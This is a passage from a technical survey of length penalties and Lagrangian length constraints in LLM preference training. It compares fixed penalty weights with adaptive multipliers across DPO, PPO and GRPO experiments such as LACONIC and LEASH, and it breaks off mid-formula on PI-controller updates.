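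A minus sign would swap those two numbers and train the policy towards longer answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) print the loss with a minus sign in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. They state the penalised objective correctly but reverse the sign of α|y| when they solve for the reward. They then explain that the gradient grows when the preferred answer is longer, which follows from the reversed formula but is the opposite of what Park and colleagues intended. Anyone who copies the loss from a secondary source can check the sign by raising α and seeing whether answers get shorter.

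#### What the weight means in DPO

In length-regularised DPO, the penalty coefficient α has a meaning on its own, although Ramirez and colleagues argue that penalty coefficients do not. The Bradley-Terry model works in log-odds, so α is the amount by which one extra token raises the log-odds that annotators prefer an answer, all else equal.

Annotators' preference for length suggests a starting point for the search. On Arena, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If other annotators have the same preference, and answer lengths in the training data have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the matching weight is about 0.004 per token. A penalty with that weight would cancel the annotators' preference for length, and a larger weight would make the policy favour brevity more than they do.

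Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, generalise Park and colleagues' length term to any attribute of an answer. They add a bias term in the same place in the loss, but they learn its size from the votes during training. They prove that votes alone cannot show whether annotators are biased towards an attribute or the attribute makes answers better, because both explanations predict exactly the same choices. For length, the trainer therefore cannot tell from preference data how much of the 0.004 is a taste for padding and how much is a taste for useful detail, and has to decide how much of it to cancel.

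Ferrara and colleagues tested their method on MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 annotators. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. The learned correction removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. A trainer can therefore reduce the lengthening without searching over α, but still has to choose a target for the correction. The default target is the reference model's rate of long answers.

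### What the formula predicts and what models do

Park and colleagues' appendix has a case where the formula can be compared with a trained model. They fine-tuned Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with model-written answers ranked by GPT. Both runs used β = 0.1, but one was ordinary DPO and the other had α = 0.05.

With these values, each extra token should multiply an answer's probability by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and ten extra tokens should multiply it by 0.007. The rule from the previous section is that mean length falls at a rate equal to its variance divided by β. If answers to the same prompt have lengths with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the predicted reduction is 0.05 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 1,250 tokens. This is more than four times the length of the answers, so the optimal policy would write only the shortest answers available.

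The measured mean fell from 276 tokens to 269. Answers to opening questions grew by 3 tokens, while answers to follow-up questions shrank by 17. The MT-Bench quality score was almost the same, 6.50 compared with 6.48. The rule would predict a reduction of only 7 tokens only if answers to the same prompt varied by less than 4 tokens, which is implausible for text of this length.

The mismatch probably arises mainly because the formula describes the end point of perfect training over all possible answers, while the real run passed once through a fixed set of pairs with a small learning rate. The loss is also computed only on the answers in those pairs, so the policy's behavior on its own, longer answers is extrapolation.

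Park and colleagues found evidence of a problem with this extrapolation. They computed the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), for models they had trained with different length penalties. On answers from the dataset, this reward had little or no correlation with length, and under a strong penalty the correlation was negative. On answers the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. The penalty had stopped the reward from favouring length in the training answers, but not in new ones.

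The factor exp(−α/β) is therefore useful for seeing how the two weights interact, but it predicts the length of the finished model's answers poorly, so that length has to be measured.

### Results on dialogue and summarisation

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and two sets of human preferences, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. They first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it with DPO at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with and without the length penalty. For 256 test prompts, they used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the ones annotators had preferred.

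Preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 for dialogue, and 38 against 35 for summaries), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers because they let the policy move further from the reference model.

The length penalty brought answers much closer to their starting length, though they remained slightly longer on average. At the same β, it raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is a good result for the penalty because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, which put the penalised models at a disadvantage.

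The larger gains come from comparing models at matched length. Length-penalised models trained with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries. The larger β imposes a strong KL penalty that keeps the baseline close to the reference model, so the comparison shows that a length penalty is a better way to keep answers short than a large β. The length-penalised models had moved further from the reference model, which gave them more room to improve in ways other than length.

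The penalty also changed the course of training. On dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. Further training only made the answers longer and moved the model further from its starting point. The penalised model improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

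In one printed example, the user asks whether anyone can drive a rented U-Haul van. The starting model answers "No." The model trained with ordinary DPO gives a long paragraph that includes irrelevant remarks about plastic packaging and the environment. The penalised model says in two sentences that a driver needs a licence and at least 2.5 years of experience. This answer is more direct, but the 2.5-year rule appears to be invented, and a length penalty does not measure accuracy.

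These results cover one model size and two datasets, with an early GPT-4 as the judge, so we can't expect the same percentages from a current model. The matched-length comparison is still a sound way to test a penalty, because it prevents the judge's length bias from deciding the outcome.

### Whether published weights transfer

Park and colleagues list sweep weights of 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogue and 0.2 and 0.5 for summaries, which are 40 to 50 times larger. Some difference is natural because summaries are shorter and vary less in length. The standard deviation of answer length is about 74 tokens in the dialogue data and 14 in the summaries, so the weight should be about five times larger for summaries to give the same penalty per standard deviation.

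α can be read as log-odds per token, so multiplying it by the standard deviation of length in tokens gives the log-odds advantage that the loss attributes to an answer one standard deviation longer.

| Dataset | Standard deviation of length | α | Implied win rate of an answer one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 74 tokens | 0.005 | 59% |
| Dialogue | 74 tokens | 0.01 | 68% |
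| Summaries | 14 tokens | 0.05 | 67% |
| Summaries | 14 tokens | 0.2 | 94% |
| Summaries | 14 tokens | 0.5 | 99.9% |

The weight of 0.05 also comes from Park and colleagues, who give it for summaries when they compare the lengths of answers from different models. Another set of their plots for summaries uses 0.02 and 0.05. These values mean nearly the same thing as the dialogue weights, whereas with 0.2 and 0.5, length would decide almost every vote. The description of the sweep most likely has a misplaced decimal point. The dialogue weights are also inconsistent, since the two-epoch run has α = 0.1, ten times the largest weight in the dialogue sweep.

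If 0.02 and 0.05 are the right values, the weights transferred well between the two tasks after accounting for the spread of lengths. But a reader who copied 0.5 into a new project would make the penalty ten times too strong.

Later work has used a wide range of values. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) uses length-regularised DPO as a baseline, with α = 0.003 and β = 0.1 chosen by a search on validation data. That α is about a seventeenth of the weight in the Phi-2 experiment, at the same β. The models and data differ, so both values could be right. Ramirez and colleagues explain that weights seldom transfer because a weight's effect depends on the scale and shape of everything else in the objective. They add that the effect often changes nonlinearly with the weight, which makes it hard to predict even within one task.

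### Repeating the training with fresh answers

DPO works better when it runs in rounds, with the current model writing new answers each time for a reward model to compare. The length problem then compounds, because each round starts from a model that the last round made more verbose. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied Park and colleagues' loss to this iterative training.

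They started from OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round of training used existing answers from a public dataset. In each later round, the model wrote two answers per prompt, a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one, and they trained the model on the resulting pairs. The latest version of the model served as the reference model for the next round.

They set α to 0.02 without searching for the best value. They also left the penalty out of the first round, because the best models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 test questions, wrote answers of about 2,000 characters. Their own model's answers had averaged 1,376 characters, so there was room for them to grow. This amounts to choosing a target length and turning the penalty on by hand when the model reaches it.

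| Model | Mean length (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, no penalty | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2, α = 0.02 | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3, α = 0.02 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3, never penalised | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if the two answers were equally long. Without the penalty, the model won more comparisons outright, but much of its advantage came from length. With the penalty, length stayed near 2,000 for two rounds while both win rates rose.

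The theory suggests why a fixed weight can hold length steady over several rounds. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp((r − α|y|)/β), so both the reward and the penalty accumulate. Answers keep growing if an extra token adds more reward than α, and keep shrinking if it adds less. A stable length means that the weight of 0.02 happened to match the reward added by an extra token in answers of about that length. With a different reward model, the same weight would balance the reward at a different length.

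The results on other tests were mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 72.0% before training to 73.7% after the first round, then fell to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. The penalty started in the second round and may have caused the drop, since mathematical answers suffer when a model leaves out steps. But the second round was also the first to train on the model's own answers, and Liu and colleagues give no mathematics score for the model without a penalty, so either change could be responsible.

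A later test was less favourable to hand-set penalties. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) includes length-regularised DPO as a baseline, with weights of 0.1 and 0.01 tried in the first round. This baseline reduced mean length by only about 6%, from 1,709 to 1,613.

The same paper tried subtracting a length penalty, α|y|, from the reward model's score before choosing the preferred answer in each pair. The penalty matters only when it changes which answer is preferred. With α = 0.001, an answer 200 tokens longer than the other loses if its reward advantage is below 0.2. Of the weights 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the middle one shortened answers most in the first round. Over four rounds, the total reduction in length was limited and performance fell.

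### How sensitive the result is to the weight

In the worked example, a moderate change in α can ruin one kind of answer while barely affecting another. The factual question has τ = 20 and the explanation has τ = 200, and both rewards approach 1 as the answers get longer.

| α | Factual question | Explanation | Reward, factual | Reward, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 78 tokens | 322 tokens | 0.98 | 0.80 |
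| 0.002 | 64 | 183 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 0.003 | 56 | 102 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 0.004 | 51 | 45 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 0.005 | 46 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

At α = 0.004, the explanation is shorter than the factual answer, although its content needs ten times as many tokens. At 0.005, reward is highest when the model gives no explanation at all. The factual answer loses only 0.08 of its reward over the whole range, so a trainer whose test prompts are mostly factual questions would see shorter answers with almost no drop in reward.

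The model gives an empty answer once α reaches A/τ. This threshold is 0.005 for the explanation and 0.05 for the factual question, so as α rises, the prompts that need the most text are the first to get empty answers. A KL penalty would make the decline less abrupt, because the reference model seldom gives an empty explanation.

A penalty can also make training fail. With Singhal and colleagues' penalty, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT and Stack, so they report no lengths or win rates for these datasets. They saw similar patterns with other values of N, and similar failures when they penalised only the tokens beyond a threshold. Stricter versions generally made training less likely to succeed.

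Their explanation is that PPO had been raising the reward mainly through length, so a length penalty removed most of what it could improve. The size of the penalty on WebGPT fits this explanation: an answer lost one standard deviation of reward for every 100 extra tokens. Reward and length had a correlation of 0.72, so an answer one standard deviation longer gained about 0.72 standard deviations of reward. If the standard deviation of length was about 72 tokens, the penalty would have cancelled this gain almost exactly, leaving PPO only the weaker signals in the reward model to learn from.

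Training succeeded on RLCD. The mean length was 59 tokens before PPO, 94 after ordinary PPO and 72 after PPO with the penalty, so the penalty removed 22 of the 35 added tokens. The penalised model won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, a statistically significant loss, while the starting model won 37%. The penalty therefore removed almost half of PPO's improvement, at least according to judges that may have favoured length. Scaling the penalty by the spread of the reward had solved the problem of units, but the trainer still had to choose the right strength.

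#### The cost of finding an acceptable weight

Ramirez and colleagues measured the effort needed to find a penalty weight by search, in a task unrelated to language. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while penalising its density, the share of its weights that are active. They aimed for a density within one percentage point of 50%. They first trained with a very small and a very large penalty weight, then repeatedly tried the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the range that bracketed the target density.

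| Training run | Penalty weight | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs. Density fell smoothly but unevenly as the weight increased. Multiplying the weight by 32, from 0.001 to 0.0316, lowered density by 16 points, while multiplying it by less than 6, from 0.178 to 1, lowered density by 29 points.

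The search took seven runs partly because of the method used to choose the weights. After the fourth run, linear interpolation between the results for 0.178 and 1 on the logarithmic scale would have suggested a weight of 0.23. Judging by the later runs on either side of it, that weight gives a density very close to 50%, so a fifth run would probably have been enough. The number of runs needed also depends on how precise the target is. Someone who only needed a density below 50% had a valid network after the second run, and one at 39% after the fifth. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, so overshooting the target did no visible harm in this task, but in a language model penalized for length, overshooting can cut content that readers need.

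### When a hand-set weight is good enough

The number of runs a search takes depends mostly on how precise the length has to be. In the worked example, any weight from about 0.00063 to 0.0016 gives a mean between 150 and 250 tokens. The largest of these weights is 2.5 times the smallest, so a grid that doubles the weight at each step must include one that works. If the mean has to be between 195 and 205 tokens, the largest acceptable weight is only about 10% above the smallest. Covering a tenfold range finely enough would then take about 25 weights, or several rounds of a search like Ramirez and colleagues'.

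A hand-set weight is therefore adequate for a chat assistant whose owner wants noticeably shorter answers but has no particular length in mind. Liu and colleagues' results support this, since an untuned weight of α = 0.02 kept the average length within about 3% of 2,000 characters for two rounds. A single weight works better when the prompts call for answers of similar length, because it then affects them all in much the same way.

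The weight stays adequate only while the rest of the training setup is unchanged. A new reward model, a different β or a different mix of prompts can each alter the length that a given α produces. A team that retrains often will either repeat the search each time or accept whatever length the old weight gives. For a single model with a loose target, a search of three or four runs on a doubling grid is reasonable, and the code needs only one extra term in the reward or the loss.

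## Setting a target length and letting training find the weight

The usual way to find the penalty weight λ that meets a length budget B is a *primal-dual method*, which alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The trainer no longer chooses λ but must still choose a step size η, which sets how fast λ changes.

### The algorithm

The trainer picks B, η and a starting value for λ, often zero. Each training step then has four parts:

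1. Sample several answers to each prompt in a batch and score them with the reward model.
2. Subtract λ · len(y) from each answer's score.
3. Update the policy on the penalised scores with PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm.
4. Compute the mean length L̄ of the sampled answers and set λ ← max(0, λ + η · (L̄/B − 1)).

Only the last part, the update to λ, is new. λ rises by 0.1η when answers average 10% over budget and falls by the same amount when they average 10% under. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, since a negative λ would reward length. With η = 0, λ never changes and the method becomes an ordinary fixed penalty.

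Constrained training needs little extra computation. Ramirez and colleagues found that it took about 5% longer than penalised training on one small task and under 2% longer on another. The overhead should be even lower for a length limit, because the training code already has the length of each answer.

### A worked run

The earlier example with factual questions and explanations is simple enough to run by hand. The budget is 200 tokens, and λ starts at 0.0005, half the value the budget requires. Suppose the policy reaches its best lengths for the current λ before each update.

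| Round | λ with η = 0.001 | Mean length | λ with η = 0.01 | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00050 | 276 | 0.0005 | 276 |
| 2 | 0.00088 | 214 | 0.0043 | 39 |
| 3 | 0.00095 | 206 | 0 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.00098 | 202 | | |

In the first round, the mean length is 38% over the target. The smaller step size adds 0.00038 to the penalty weight λ, which brings the mean most of the way down to 200 tokens. The larger step size adds ten times as much and takes λ to more than four times the right value. Answers shrink to 39 tokens, 80% under the target, so the next update subtracts 0.008, which takes λ to zero and leaves no penalty on length.

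The run with η = 0.01 never recovers. If answers are capped at 1,000 tokens, their mean length in the following rounds is 1,000, 2, 5, 9, 15 and 150 tokens, and then 1,000 again. In the four rounds with means from 2 to 15 tokens, the model gives no explanation.

The step size η can be chosen from how strongly length responds to λ. Near the target, the mean length falls by 1.1 tokens for each 1% rise in λ, or 110,000 tokens per unit of λ. Each token of excess raises λ by η/200, which shortens the mean by 550η tokens. With η = 0.001, each round removes 55% of the remaining error, so the excess falls from 14 tokens to 6 and then to 2. Above about 0.0018, the update overshoots the target, and above about 0.0036, each overshoot is larger than the error before it.

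The scale of the reward still matters, though less than it does for a fixed weight. If all scores double, the same penalty step size η corrects 28% of the error per round, and the run still ends at 200 tokens but takes longer to get there. If scores shrink to a tenth, η = 0.001 is too large and the run fails. Multiplying η by the spread of the scores, rather than dividing by it, keeps the behaviour the same, because smaller scores need a smaller step.

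### LACONIC

The most detailed experiments with this algorithm are in mathematical reasoning. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it with GRPO to shorten the reasoning of small models. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Length is measured relative to the budget, as (L − B)/B, so the multiplier λ has a different unit from the one above. With B = 1,500, a λ of 0.3 is a penalty of 0.0002 per token.

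#### Why the linear cost made answers collapse

The Lagrangian method prescribes the cost (L − B)/B, which penalizes answers over the budget and gives a bonus to answers under it. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with this cost and a budget of 1,500 tokens, answers became extremely short early in training and the reward dropped sharply. On Qwen-Math-1.5B, the mean length fell below 10 tokens and accuracy during training dropped from 40% to 8%.

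They argue that any λ above zero encourages the model to shorten every answer, including those already within the budget. The effect may have been so strong because GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, their scores differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. For three wrong answers of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, the normalised scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 whether λ is 0.3 or 0.001. The same happens when all the answers are right, so in both cases lowering λ doesn't reduce the pressure to shorten answers unless λ reaches zero.

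Both models recovered later in training. Qwen-Math-1.5B ended with nearly the same accuracy and length under the linear cost as under the replacement described below. DeepScaleR-1.5B ended at 3,281 tokens, more than twice the budget. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so λ would keep more of its meaning in preference tuning, and the collapse might be milder there.

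#### The clipped cost and the ceiling

LACONIC's remedy is to charge only for the excess:

c = max(0, (L − B)/B).

The penalty is zero for every answer within the budget, so shortening those answers further doesn't reduce it. The update to the multiplier λ still uses the plain mean L̄, so λ falls whenever L̄ is below B.

A second safeguard caps λ. With a very large λ, a correct answer that runs long would score below a wrong answer that stays short. The wrong one scores 0, and the correct one scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B. To keep the correct answer ahead at every length up to the generation cap Lmax, Liu, Zhao and colleagues set the ceiling at

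Λ = B/(Lmax − B).

If B is 1,000 and Lmax is 4,000, the ceiling is one third. At that value, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 0 and ties with a wrong one. The formula depends on a reward of 0 or 1. With a learned reward model, the trainer would have to decide what difference in score separates a good answer from a bad one and multiply the ceiling by it.

#### How strong the guarantee is

Clipping changes the problem the algorithm solves, so the trained policy may earn less expected reward than the best policy within the budget. *LACONIC* proves that this loss is at most λ · C, where λ is the final multiplier and C is the best policy's average clipped cost. With the ceiling above, the loss is at most B/Lmax.

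The bound is weak when the cap is close to the budget. If Lmax is twice B, the bound allows a loss of 0.5, so a policy that could have answered 80% of questions correctly might answer only 30%. The main experiment had almost exactly this ratio, with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 4K during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe the bound as conservative and often loose, and the losses they measured are far smaller.

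The proof also assumes that each policy update finds the exact optimum, that length never rises as λ rises, and that some λ below the ceiling is enough to meet the budget. When the budget is tight, a trainer would want to find out whether the last assumption holds rather than assume it. Convergence also requires η to be below a limit that depends on how steeply length falls as λ rises, as in the worked run.

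#### What clipping would do under a preference reward

In mathematics, extra words don't increase the reward for a correct answer, so training puts little pressure on answers below the budget to get longer. Rewards learned from preferences often do rise with length, and the worked example shows the effect of clipping in that case.

With B = 200 and no penalty below it, factual answers grow to 200 tokens, just as they grew to 300 under the hard cap described earlier. Explanations must then also average 200, down from 322, because no short answers remain to offset them. The multiplier rises to 0.0018 per token, at which point an explanation gains nothing by exceeding 200 tokens. Mean reward falls from 0.89 to 0.82, which is within the loss of 0.11 that the proof allows here.

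In this example, clipping turns a budget for the average length into a limit on each answer, and answers below the limit get padded. The KL penalty would slow the padding, but if the reward model favors longer answers, the trainer should watch how long answers to simple questions become. A linear length penalty with a small step size avoids the problem if training stays stable.

#### Results on mathematics

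Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems.

| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Correct | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed penalty weight | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune (cap lowered in stages) | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

LACONIC halved the length of the untuned model's answers and lost less than a point of accuracy. The multiplier accounts for only part of the shortening, because ordinary GRPO, which doesn't use one, removed a third of the tokens under the same length cap. GRPO presumably did so because an answer that runs into the cap rarely earns a reward. LACONIC's answers were 29% shorter than GRPO's.

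Accuracy also fell on hard problems, which the average doesn't show. It dropped from 38.8% to 34.8% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 51.9% to 49.0% on OlympiadBench. A rise from 27.6% to 31.8% on Minerva, a set of technical questions, offset most of these losses in the average. The larger Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern. With a budget of 1,000, it used 46% fewer tokens than under ordinary GRPO, but it scored 52.2% instead of 55.0% and lost seven points on AIME.

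#### Whether the comparison with a fixed weight is fair

The table has only one row for the fixed-weight method, while LACONIC's own method appears with four different budgets. *LACONIC* doesn't give the fixed weight or indicate that other weights were tried. Changing the weight trades accuracy against length, giving results that range from longer, more accurate answers to shorter, less accurate ones. A single result can't show that the fixed-weight method is worse across that whole range.

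In a second, more informative experiment, Liu, Zhao and colleagues held λ fixed and kept the rest of their method the same, with B = 1,000.

| Multiplier | Correct | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The last two rows have similar lengths, but the adaptive run's accuracy is more than five points higher. Linear interpolation between the results for the two larger fixed weights gives about 42% accuracy at 1,643 tokens, which leaves the gap at five points.

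This favours the adaptive multiplier, though only three penalty weights were tested, and the two that matter most differ by a factor of five. The runs also look noisy. A weight of 0.001 barely shortened answers compared with ordinary GRPO, yet accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

If both methods found the exact optimum, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier would do just as well, so any advantage must come from what happens during training. The adaptive multiplier can return to zero once answers fit the budget, and the policy then trains on correctness alone. A fixed weight, however small, still has its full effect in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong and some exceed the budget. This difference may explain much of the gap between the methods, and it means that a fixed penalty switched off late in training would have been a stronger baseline.

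### Why answers can exceed the budget after training

During LACONIC's training, the mean length quickly dropped below the budget and then stayed near it. The mean length on the test problems was higher at every budget.

| Budget | Mean tokens, four tests | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 1,556 | 3,976 |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 1,516 | 3,803 |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 1,353 | 3,458 |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 1,049 | 2,665 |

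The multiplier controls the average length over the training prompts, and the test prompts are a different mixture. The overall figure weights the four tests equally, so AIME, whose problems need long solutions, makes up a quarter of it. On MATH, which is easier, answers were shorter than the budget at every setting except the tightest.

Training also capped answers at 4K tokens, while testing allowed 32K. If 5% of answers reach a 4,000-token cap but would otherwise run to 15,000, the mean length measured in training is 550 tokens too low, and the multiplier doesn't account for the missing tokens.

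A trainer who needs a certain length in use should therefore measure it on prompts like the real ones, with the real cap, and then adjust the budget B. A mean of 2,000 tokens on these four tests would have required a budget of about 1,375, by interpolation in the table. The budget needs some tuning as well, but it is easier to tune than a weight because it is in tokens and the trainer can see from the first run roughly how far off it is.

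### A second test on mathematics

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same algorithm, with a clipped length cost and a multiplier that follows the mean, but protects correct answers differently. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the score after subtracting the penalty is clipped to stay between those values. A wrong answer already has the lowest possible score, so its length can't reduce it further. A correct answer can fall to −1 but never below a wrong one, whatever the multiplier. This removes the need for a ceiling that depends on Lmax, as well as the length pressure from groups in which every answer is wrong.

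For each setting they trained a companion model with the multiplier held at its starting value.

| Model and target | Adaptive: correct, tokens | Fixed: correct, tokens | Untuned: correct, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4k | 33.9%, 5,873 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.1%, 15,727 |
| 4B, 12k | 74.6%, 14,428 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 75.5%, 19,553 |
| 4B, 8k | 70.1%, 12,042 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 75.5%, 19,553 |

The adaptive runs were shorter and more accurate in the first two settings and practically tied in the third. This experiment tried only one fixed weight per setting, which is also a weakness of LACONIC's main comparison. The step size was 0.05 for the 8k target and 0.005 for the other two, so this multiplier may have needed some tuning of its own.

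Response lengths on the test problems missed all three targets by 20% to 51%, even though training and testing had the same 32K limit. This is probably because the test problems were harder than the training problems.

In the 4k run, the multiplier λ rose for about 150 steps, then fell steadily and was close to zero by step 450. By then the mean length in training was near 2,000 tokens, half the target, and it stayed there after the penalty had almost vanished. Rewarding correctness doesn't push a model to write more than it needs to. A reward model that scores long answers higher would push the length back up, and λ would have to settle at a positive value, as it does in the worked example.

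### Holding length within a range

Most chat models should give answers that are neither too short nor too long, and a trainer can set both a lower and an upper limit on length. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) did this in instruction tuning, where a model learns from example answers instead of preferences. It replaced the learned multiplier with a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that grows as the mean length approaches a limit.

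While the mean length is inside a limit, the penalty is −μ log(slack), where slack is the number of tokens left before the limit and μ controls the penalty's strength. With two limits, the weight on each is μ/(2 · slack). If μ is 0.1, the weight is 0.005 when the mean is 10 tokens inside a limit and 0.05 when it is 1 token inside. Past the limit, the weight is constant, at 5 for this μ. Training lowers μ gradually, so the penalty is gentle at first and ends up close to a hard limit.

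They trained LLaMA-7B on UltraChat, a set of instructional conversations, with ten length ranges. The mean length on held-out prompts was inside the range every time. The model averaged 121.6 tokens without constraints, 92.7 with a range of 87.5 to 100, and 64.4 with a range of 50 to 75. The model probably stayed within these limits, but not those on mathematics, because the test prompts here came from the same source as the training prompts.

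The constraints hardly changed the model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts the dataset's answers. That is reassuring about general ability, but it is little evidence that the model's own short answers are good, because the measure doesn't include them.

#### Experiments with preference data

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) give a rare example of Lagrangian length control in preference tuning. Their method learns from preference pairs under a KL penalty. It maximises the preference for one quality, such as helpfulness, and uses a multiplier for each other quality to keep that quality above a threshold. To keep length within a range, they set one threshold on the token count and another on its negative. The mean length of answers from Zephyr-7B, a chat model, stayed inside each range they tried, and helpfulness improved.

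The method also deals with part of the gap between training and use. A finite dataset gives only an estimate of how well a policy meets a threshold, and that estimate may be too optimistic. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore reweight the data, within a set distance from the original, to make the constraint look harder to meet, and require the policy to satisfy this pessimistic version. The resulting safety margin covers estimation errors but not a switch to a different kind of prompt.

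This experiment didn't compare the length constraint with a fixed weight, so it shows that the approach can work on preference data, but not whether it beats a sweep of fixed weights. The survey *Controllable Text Summarization* (2023) lists an earlier precedent, a 2021 method that used constrained reinforcement learning to control several attributes of a summary.

The multiplier's update doesn't depend on GRPO, so a trainer could also apply it to iterative DPO. After each round, the trainer would raise or lower α for the next round based on the mean length of the model's new answers. The iterative experiment described earlier used a crude, manual version of this method.

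#### Fixing the quality instead of the length

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) fixes a performance threshold instead of a target length, and looks for the shortest length budget that keeps performance above it. While the model meets the threshold, the multiplier on the performance constraint stays small and the budget shrinks. This suits a trainer who knows how accurate the model must be but not how many tokens that takes.

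In the worked example, requiring a mean reward of 0.89 gives the same answers as a budget of 200 tokens. If all reward scores double, however, a threshold of 0.89 becomes far easier to meet, while the token budget keeps its meaning. This is not a problem for mathematics, where the threshold is a share of correct answers, but a learned reward model brings back the problem of units.

### Keeping the multiplier stable

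#### A sweep of step sizes against a sweep of weights

Ramirez and colleagues used a toy problem, a linear classifier with 400 data points, to compare how hard it is to choose a step size and a fixed weight. The constraint required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from zero to 100, both as fixed weights and as step sizes.

Fifteen of the step sizes brought the probability to within a percentage point of 70%, and no fixed weight did. The 14 smallest weights left it between 50% and 54%, and the next one, 2.15, pushed it to 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. The Lagrangian runs that hit the target reached 84% accuracy. The five smallest step sizes failed. One was zero, which keeps the multiplier from moving, and the other four were too slow for the 10,000 training iterations.

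Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer grid may well find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. Interpolating between those two runs suggests about 1.8, and the successful Lagrangian runs settled at about 1.83. But the sweep shows that the weight needs much more precise tuning than the step size. Acceptable step sizes covered a range of more than 10,000 to one, while any acceptable weights lay within a range of about two to one.

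This problem tolerated unusually large step sizes, and even 100 worked. The classifier used all its data at every step, so its measurements contained no sampling noise. Evidence from language models is mixed. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues raised η from 0.001 to 0.01, LACONIC's accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%, and its output length between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. Dhillon and colleagues also trained models with learned multipliers but found them "extremely sensitive" to the learning rate, so they preferred a barrier. The difference may arise because LACONIC's clipped cost and ceiling limit the damage from an overshoot.

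#### Why the multiplier overshoots

In the worked run, the policy adapted fully before each update of λ. In real training, the policy changes only slightly at each step. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) explains that the multiplier λ is a running total of past violations. It therefore keeps growing while answers are too long, even if they are getting shorter. By the time the mean length reaches B, λ is too high, and the mean keeps falling below B.

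Suppose that in the worked example the mean moves only a tenth of the way to its best value at each step. With η = 0.001, which worked smoothly before, a small error now makes the mean swing above and below 200 in cycles of about 27 steps, each roughly half the size of the last. If η is above 0.0018, the swings grow.

#### Damped updates

The standard cure comes from control engineering, where a *PI controller* responds both to the accumulated error (the integral part) and to the current error (the proportional part). Writing e for the relative excess L̄/B − 1, the update becomes

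λ ← max(0, λ + η · e + κ · (e − e_prev)),

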